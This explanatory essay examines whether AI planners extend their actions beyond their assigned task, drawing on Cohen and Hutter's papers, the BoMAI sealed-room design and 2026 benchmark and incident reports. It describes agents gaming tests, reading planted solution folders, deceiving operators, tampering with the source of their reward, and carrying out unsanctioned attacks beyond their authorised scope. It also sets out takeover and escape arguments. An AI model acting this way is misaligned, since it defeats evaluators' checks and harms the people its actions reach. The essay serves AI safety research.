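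### A question-answerer with goals

An early version of the argument appears in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He was responding to people who wanted to build an "Oracle AI", a superintelligence that only answers questions, and who thought it would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". An Oracle has to find the right answer among a vast number of possible outputs, so the goal of answering questions leads to subgoals. His examples are choosing efficient problem-solving strategies, improving its own code and acquiring necessary information.

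Yudkowsky thinks people miss this because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone asked the time glances at a watch and replies, without thinking about having bought the watch or having learned as a baby to turn their head.

He also considers forbidding the Oracle from affecting the world except through its answers. No computer could obey this rule, because even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects slightly. The designer would therefore have to specify which effects count, and a superintelligence might divide the world into different categories from ours.

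The essay makes a good case that a question-answerer needs to direct its own thinking. It says less about how this would lead the system to act outside its computer. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, fill in the missing steps before arguing against the result. They call it the Attention Director Argument and apply it to an AI that learns to imitate people:

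1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then devote all available resources to the goal.
5. The process that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

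Suppose an AI has to predict an experienced driver's next turn. Some process inside it makes a relevance judgment when it decides whether to spend computation on Friday traffic or on a low bridge. According to the argument, the same process would eventually find that it could predict the driver better by using all the world's computers, or by arranging for the driver to behave more predictably.

### Two models of what an action changes

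Cohen and Hutter object that "most goals" is too loose. Taking control of humanity is most plausible as a step towards a long-term goal, and predicting the next action is a very short-term one. Their main objection, however, is about what the attention-directing process would believe. To pursue any goal, it needs some model of what its actions change. They compare two:

- **Model N.** Its actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction. The model ignores anything that happens as a result after that computation ends.
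- **Model M.** Its actions determine what a particular computer on Earth does, and that computer can affect the rest of the planet.

Both models need detailed knowledge of the outside world, because the process helps to predict people who live there. Only Model M includes a way for the process's own actions to affect that world. Model N's task model can therefore be as wide as Model M's, but its effect model is much narrower.

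Model N also fits everything the process has experienced. Engineers work hard to make computers follow their programs exactly, so a computation has no visible effect outside the computer until it produces its output. An unusual computation might make the hardware misbehave and affect something nearby. But the process would have no evidence that it could cause this until it had done so once, and Cohen and Hutter think that is very unlikely to happen by accident.

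An AI that predicts people well must already understand the Earth, including its own computer, so one might object that Model N saves nothing. Cohen and Hutter answer that this understanding tells the process only about the actions it really takes. To choose between actions, it also has to predict the results of ones it won't take. For example, a full record of a van's day shows which way it turned at every corner. To find out whether another turn would have been better, a planner has to insert that turn into the record and work out what would have followed.

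Model M therefore needs an extra rule that finds one particular computer on Earth and replaces its state with whichever action the process is considering. Knowledge of physics doesn't supply this rule, because the world has no inputs or outputs. Model N also needs a rule, but a much simpler one, since it only has to change a variable in a small computation.

If simpler models start out more probable, as Occam's razor suggests, Bayes' rule shows why Model N keeps its lead:

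$$\frac{P(M \mid d)}{P(N \mid d)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(d \mid M)}{P(d \mid N)}$$

Here $d$ is everything observed so far. Suppose Model N starts out 1,000 times as probable as Model M. If both predict the observations equally well, the last fraction equals 1 and Model N stays 1,000 times as probable, however much data arrives.

A process that weighed both models might still act on Model M, despite its probability of about one in a thousand, if the possible gain were large enough. But the gain from a single prediction is limited. If the AI is already 95% accurate, control over the whole planet could add at most 5 percentage points. Multiplied by one in a thousand, that is 0.005 points, so almost any loss of accuracy under Model N would outweigh it.

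Cohen and Hutter also question whether the process would think of itself as living in a lasting world. People believe in one because their survival depends on it. The process exists only because it helps the AI predict accurately, so it doesn't need to represent anything beyond the next adjustment to the AI's parameters. It also doesn't need an idea of which part of the world it "is". Today's planning programs seem to work without one, and Cohen and Hutter see no theoretical limit on how well such a planner could perform. This supports Ngo's side of the 2021 debate about whether an AI would easily come to model itself.

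The reply is persuasive for a pure imitator. It shows that a system can know a great deal about the world and still have no reason to think it can change that world. It also shows that the five-premise argument is weak where it assumes that a planner's relevance judgments will generalise to things it has never seen its own actions affect.

### Agents that see their effects

An agent trained with tools sees the effects of its actions. If the delivery planner sends the dispatcher a message during training, it may receive a reply, see the second van arrive early and earn a higher score. Under Model N, in which nothing outside the computation responds to the planner's actions, these events would be coincidences.

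Suppose each observation is ten times as probable under a wider model, in which messages affect the dispatcher, as it is under Model N. Even if a preference for simplicity makes Model N 1,000 times as probable at the start, three such observations make the two models equally probable, and a fourth makes the wider model ten times as probable.

A planner's model can widen without including the whole Earth. The planner could learn that messages affect the dispatcher without learning that an unusual computation might affect the depot's wiring. A preference for simpler models would still favour leaving out the wiring, because the wiring explains nothing the planner has observed.

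With people, simplicity may favour a wider model. Suppose the planner has exchanged messages with 50 people at the firm. It could store 50 facts about who responds, or one rule that people tend to respond to messages. The rule is simpler, and it also covers the depot manager, the customers and anyone else with an email address. A planner built on a language model was trained on many examples of the rule. Accidental effects are also much more likely with people than with hardware. Engineers design computers so that a computation has no unintended effects, but an ordinary message can easily influence its reader in ways the sender didn't plan.

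Another of Cohen and Hutter's points also depends on whether the system has tools. They consider the argument that an AI able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, and that this planner will try to gain control over people. They reply that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. An imitator that simulates someone planning to buy computer parts by email doesn't send any emails, but an agent with an email account can send the messages it plans.

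Cohen and Hutter don't claim that their reply covers such agents. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious danger. Today's leading language models combine the two. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of them as reinforcement learners with a penalty for departing too far from a purely predictive model, and warns against relying on that penalty. The argument about Models N and M therefore applies fairly well to the first stage of training, when such a model only predicts text, and much less well to later training in which it uses tools and earns rewards for the results.

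### An agent in a sealed room

The designer of an agent that learns from reward could try to ensure that influencing the outside world never raises the reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent for which this would be true, called BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence".

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. The button that opens the door ends the episode first, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. Each episode also has a time limit.

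BoMAI is myopic because it chooses its actions only to maximise the total reward for the current episode. Suppose it could persuade the operator to leave the room and build it a larger computer. The episode's rewards would already be fixed when the operator left, so the larger computer could not increase them. BoMAI might benefit in later episodes, but it doesn't consider those when choosing its current actions.

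Most of the time, BoMAI plans using its most probable world model. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this becomes rarer as BoMAI has less to learn from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if the true environment is among the models it considers. They expect it to do far better, because people probably don't learn everything they could from what they observe. If they are right, a planner can be very capable without any reason to influence the outside world.

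The room doesn't keep BoMAI focused on the operator's task, however. If the operator asks for a cancer treatment, BoMAI gains by giving an answer that convinces the operator, whether or not the treatment works. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because operators can experiment with ways to correct it, such as asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against the treatment. BoMAI could also try to get a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the room. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. BoMAI's effects are therefore limited by the room and by what the operator does afterwards. It can still steer the operator's beliefs, though a strict definition of its task might exclude doing so.

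### Believing that outside influence is useless

The sealed room makes outside influence useless in fact, but BoMAI has to learn its world model and might not learn this. The computer stores each reward in its memory after the operator types it. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the typed number and the stored number are always the same, so BoMAI's experience fits two models:

- The reward is the number that the operator types.
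- The reward is the number in the computer's memory.

If BoMAI plans with the second model, it might find a reason to influence the outside world. It could trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving, that would later change the stored number to the maximum. This wouldn't increase reward as BoMAI's designers defined it, but BoMAI would expect it to. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram of what can affect what doesn't show how an agent will behave, because the agent acts on its own model.

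They try to solve this by making BoMAI favour models that use little memory while an episode is in progress. A model can use as much memory as it needs between episodes, so it can wait until then to work out what has happened outside. It has only $\ell$ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode, and its starting probability is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

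If $\beta$ is 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra memory cells starts out about a million times less probable, all else being equal. The hope is that a model can predict the typed rewards by representing only the room and treating the outside world as frozen. A model in which the present rewards depend on the operator's later activities must also represent those activities, so it should need more memory.

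Cohen and colleagues call a world model "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. They prove that by making $\beta$ small enough, a designer can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models as close to 1 as desired. The proof requires three main assumptions:

- The true environment is one of the models BoMAI considers.
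- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer running BoMAI.

The assumption about memory is the least certain. As evidence for it, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, and found that agents for larger environments used more memory. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. It is fairly indirect evidence about whether modeling a room and the world outside takes more memory than modeling the room alone.

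The proof also covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior, so it doesn't limit how many episodes BoMAI might spend planning with a model that isn't benign. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this period should be safe. The mentor can repeatedly show BoMAI that opening the door early ends its rewards, and Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn this long before it can model the outside world well enough to make detailed plans there.

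Nobody could build BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Its design would also be useless for many jobs. A delivery firm, for example, wants to reward a planner for parcels that arrive on time, but no parcel arrives while the door is closed. The firm could ask an operator to judge each route before the van leaves, but it would then reward routes that look good to the operator.

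BoMAI still shows how a designer might block the conclusion of the five-premise argument in two places. The room and the short episodes remove any actual benefit from influencing the outside world, and the memory penalty is supposed to stop BoMAI from predicting a benefit that doesn't exist. A preference for simpler models favored widening for the planner with 50 contacts, but it works against widening here because BoMAI never observes an outside event that changes its current reward, so there is nothing for a wider effect model to explain.

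### Agents that model the source of their reward

An agent without BoMAI's restrictions has a reason to look at how it gets its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a "dangerous incentive" in reinforcement learning to gain power in order to intervene in the provision of reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains how an agent could come to see the benefit of intervening.

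The argument starts from an ambiguity in the agent's data. A reward is a message that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and no observation can refute this.

Suppose the delivery firm gives its planner 1 point for each parcel that a driver scans on a customer's doorstep. The firm wants parcels delivered, but every point the planner has earned could have been for the delivery or for the scan. The planner could test which by telling a driver to scan one parcel at the depot.

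Say the planner gives the scan explanation a probability of 0.1. If that explanation is wrong, the test costs 1 point. If it is right, the planner can earn 5 extra points a day by having late parcels scanned before their deadlines. A planner that cares only about the next day expects to lose by testing:

$$0.1 \times 5 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.4$$

A planner that cares about the next 30 days expects to gain:

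$$0.1 \times 150 - 0.9 \times 1 = 14.1$$

The scanner was never part of the assignment, but planning further ahead made it relevant. The same reasoning could later apply to the computer that stores the scans and to the employees who might correct them. Cohen states the general claim on the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen* page. He expects an advanced agent with long-term plans and unfamiliar surroundings to tamper with whatever equipment provides information about its goal, unless designers take special care to prevent it. The 2022 paper reviews myopia and imitation learning as possible ways to avoid the problem, along with the authors' biggest concerns about each.

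Some critics respond that a capable agent won't try to maximise reward. Training with rewards might produce a delivery planner that aims to make deliveries rather than earn points. Cohen answers them in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay defending the 2022 paper. He accepts that an agent trained only on chess could earn high rewards just by trying to win. But suppose an agent has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess what produces reward in each new game, test the guess and act on the result. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned to do this in games would consider the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works.

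The critics also point out that people learn from rewards in the brain but don't spend their lives trying to maximise them. Cohen replies that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because they are born with instincts they didn't learn from reward. For example, people feel sexual attraction before any experience has rewarded it.

The video-game argument is strong for an agent that keeps receiving rewards and learning from them while it works. It is weaker for a delivery planner whose training ended before the firm began using it, since that planner may have no further rewards to investigate. Such a planner could still have learned to aim for high scan counts, depending on what its training rewarded and which explanations of those rewards it tried. The firm can't tell whether it did just from the fact that tampering would have increased its reward.

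### Paying in fact and paying by the planner's estimate

"Whenever widening pays" can mean that a wider scope would actually improve the planner's results, or that the planner estimates that it would. The two often differ:

| Outside thing | Would using it pay in fact? | Does the planner estimate that it would? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the dispatcher, after several have worked | yes | yes | the planner sends them |
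| A useful flaw in the computer's hardware that has never shown any effect | yes | no | the planner leaves it alone |
| The number in BoMAI's memory, if BoMAI takes it to be the reward | no | yes | BoMAI tries to change it |
| The world outside BoMAI's room, once BoMAI has a benign model | no | no | BoMAI has no reason to influence it |

The conclusion is false if it means that a planner's scope widens whenever this would in fact help the planner. A planner can miss a benefit because its experience fits a narrower model, its training objective leads it to ignore the benefit, or it is unaware of the option. Its scope can also widen when this doesn't help, as with the number in BoMAI's memory. Similarly, Cohen's essay mentions that an agent with no incentive to gain power might seek it anyway because its training found a poor strategy, though he expects such failures to become rarer as agents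 improve.

If the conclusion is about the planner's own estimates, it is close to a truism. A planner that chooses the plan it expects to do best will choose one that uses the dispatcher if it expects that plan to do best on balance, unless a constraint removes the plan from the comparison. We can't predict anything from this version until we know what the planner's estimates are like.

The most defensible version of the argument concerns how those estimates develop. A planner that acts on things outside its domain and learns from the results should make more accurate estimates, and so increasingly use what helps. Broad knowledge lets it extend those estimates to similar things it hasn't tried, such as messaging a different manager. Longer planning makes less promising options worth investigating. All three also make a planner more useful, so developers have commercial reasons to provide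 them. None is inevitable, and a planner that lacks all three could remain narrow even as it became much better at its job.

On this version, a designer also has to consider both the real benefit and the planner's estimate of it. If a firm removes the benefit but the planner still expects it, the planner may keep trying to obtain it. If the firm leaves the benefit in place and relies on the planner not detecting it, one accident in training could defeat that safeguard. Suppose a faulty traffic sensor causes the planner to send the dispatcher a false report by mistake, and the second van comes two hours early. The higher score would reinforce whatever led to the report, even though the planner had no earlier plan to deceive the dispatcher.

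## What AI agents have done when it paid to look beyond the task

Coding tests are a good place to see whether agents widen their scope when it pays, because the program that scores the work is often within the agent's reach. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended heavily on what it did with those runs:

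| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating runs instead left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They show that Sol could score far better by exploiting the test than by solving the tasks as intended, but not that it cheated for that reason. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

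### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Reward hacking means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is hard to measure because a hacked solution and a real one can earn the same score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. The instructions give the description priority, so an agent that follows them scores zero, and any pass counts as reward hacking.

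Under strict instructions to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects and 54% of another. It cheated on only 2.9% of a set of self-contained programming puzzles. On a second set of puzzles, its rate was 1% under the strict instructions but up to 92% under looser ones, which still banned changing the tests. OpenAI's o3 cheated on 33% under the strict instructions and over 85% under the looser ones. The strict wording helped much less on the software projects, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

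Letting the models end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped models from editing them. But as in the basement problem, closing one route left others open, and a model could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result.

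### Answers in a nearby folder

In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass only by cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tests what agents do when they can also pass by doing the work. It adds a folder containing the solution and the scoring tests to each of 89 programming tasks and automatically records whether an agent opens those files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent used the folder.

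| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacks" | "Avoid leaks" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

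Every model left the files alone in most runs, even without a warning, and four of the five almost never used them when clearly instructed not to. Gemini used the folder more often after a vague warning than after none, perhaps because the warning drew its attention to a shortcut it would otherwise have missed. In one run, Gemini considered whether the solution file was the vulnerability it had been told to avoid, and decided that using the file was legitimate. In another, GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that it was still allowed to run the programs inside.

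These rates exclude any hack that didn't involve the folder, but they include some fairly innocent conduct. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should keep out, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

Counting the agents that left the folder alone also overstates the evidence for narrowness. Some may never have noticed the folder, and on an easy task they had little to gain from it. After the vague warning, Sol said in one run that it would avoid "leaked labels". It had therefore considered that labels might be leaked and decided not to use them, so its model of the task had already widened when an instruction kept its plan narrow.

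### Comparisons between models

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that frontier coding models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them, some much more than others. Later comparisons also found large differences between models. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In December the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

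Gray Swan's results suggest that a very capable agent can stay within its task nearly all the time, at least in the situations it tested. However, if future models misbehave much less than Sol, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies.

### Incidents in 2026

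METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, mainly, it seems, to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In a cyber evaluation the same month, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI then suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over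 this kind of behaviour, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

In AISI's July evaluation, 112 of the 122 runs produced no unsanctioned action. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. AISI had switched off some safeguards, and it cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In the simulated test, Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

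OpenAI's own tests support the opposite conclusion about Astra. Its launch announcement reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed that evaluation in response to the Hugging Face incident. Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations like that incident but not in AISI's test, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

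### Payoff, unclear limits or habit

If the five-premise argument is right, agents should look beyond the task when they expect to gain from it, and more often when the gain is larger. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, where an honest attempt is more likely to fail. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because they counted only successful cheats, which are probably easier in code the model can understand. Their models also cheated slightly more when they could submit again after failing (38% versus 33%).

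Other evidence fits the payoff explanation less well. Of the agents that used the folder after the vague warning, half first did so in the opening quarter of the run, so many weren't using it as a last resort. AISI also reports that some agents acted outside their limits even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

Perhaps the agents didn't know where the limits were. AISI says it never specifically told them not to use the open internet in this way or not to deceive people, and that errors in some prompts led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. Clearer instructions had large effects, which also fits this explanation, but an instruction can also restrain an agent that already understood the limit.

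Confusion can't explain every case. According to OpenAI, the task prompt in AISI's July evaluation named several systems as out of scope. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of impossible tasks after being told to stop if a test was flawed, and Gemini used the folder in 16.3% of runs after being directly forbidden to. In AISI's later simulation, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI had limited the scope to listed local systems. It often asked for permission first, so it had at least represented that it might need permission. But it sometimes treated the reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

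The third explanation is that the agents were repeating habits from training. In Gray Swan's results, models given the same scenarios and instructions behaved very differently, and training is the obvious place to look for the cause. IT Brew connects reward hacking with reinforcement learning that rewards checkable results. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour. Training can also instil restraint. OpenAI says that it changed its training, from the choice of data to the grading of reinforcement learning, and that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol.

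However, a single habit of cheating would not explain the results. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two benchmarks, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. Of those four, GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. The models may have many narrow habits, or they may judge each situation separately.

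It is also hard to tell whether an agent cheats out of habit or because it currently benefits, since the habit may have formed only because cheating was rewarded in training. The difference matters for confining an agent to its task. A fixed habit should appear mostly in situations that resemble training, while an agent that responds to incentives could look beyond the task wherever it finds a new advantage.

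### Changing only the payoff

Most of these studies varied the instructions but not the payoff. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to varying the payoff while keeping the instructions fixed. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work, and some experiments changed only whether a teammate's cheat was labeled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied an accepted cheat, and most copied a rejected one. In a version where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

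So the prospect of success made a difference, but many agents cheated without it. Seeing the cheat may itself have brought to mind an option they would not otherwise have considered. It also affected what agents did later. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record before. The agents may have formed a habit, or they may have concluded that cheats were likely to pass.

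A cleaner experiment would keep the task, the instructions and the visible options the same. Suppose researchers give an agent a list of parcels and tell it to put the stops in order without contacting anyone. The agent has a working email account and the depot's records, which show that earlier planners messaged the dispatcher ten times. The researchers change only how many of those messages brought the second van early. The three explanations then predict different results:

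| Explanation | No message had worked | Five had worked | Eight had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | almost no agents send a message | some do | more do |
| Unclear limits | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Habit | some | about as many | about as many |

The instruction has to be clear, because an honest agent that thought messages were allowed would also send more of them when they worked. Researchers could check whether it is clear by asking separate copies of the agent if they may contact the dispatcher.

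Agents would probably send messages partly because earlier ones had worked and partly out of habit or leftover confusion. If 5% of agents sent a message when no earlier messages had worked and 30% did when eight had, the success of earlier messages would account for 25 percentage points, and habit or confusion for the other 5. Small effects would take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, researchers would need roughly 1,000 runs of each version.

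They would also need to repeat the experiment with more capable models, since a flat result for one model might only mean that it hadn't detected the pattern in the records. The model's written reasoning could help show whether it had, unless training had taught it to leave such reasoning out.
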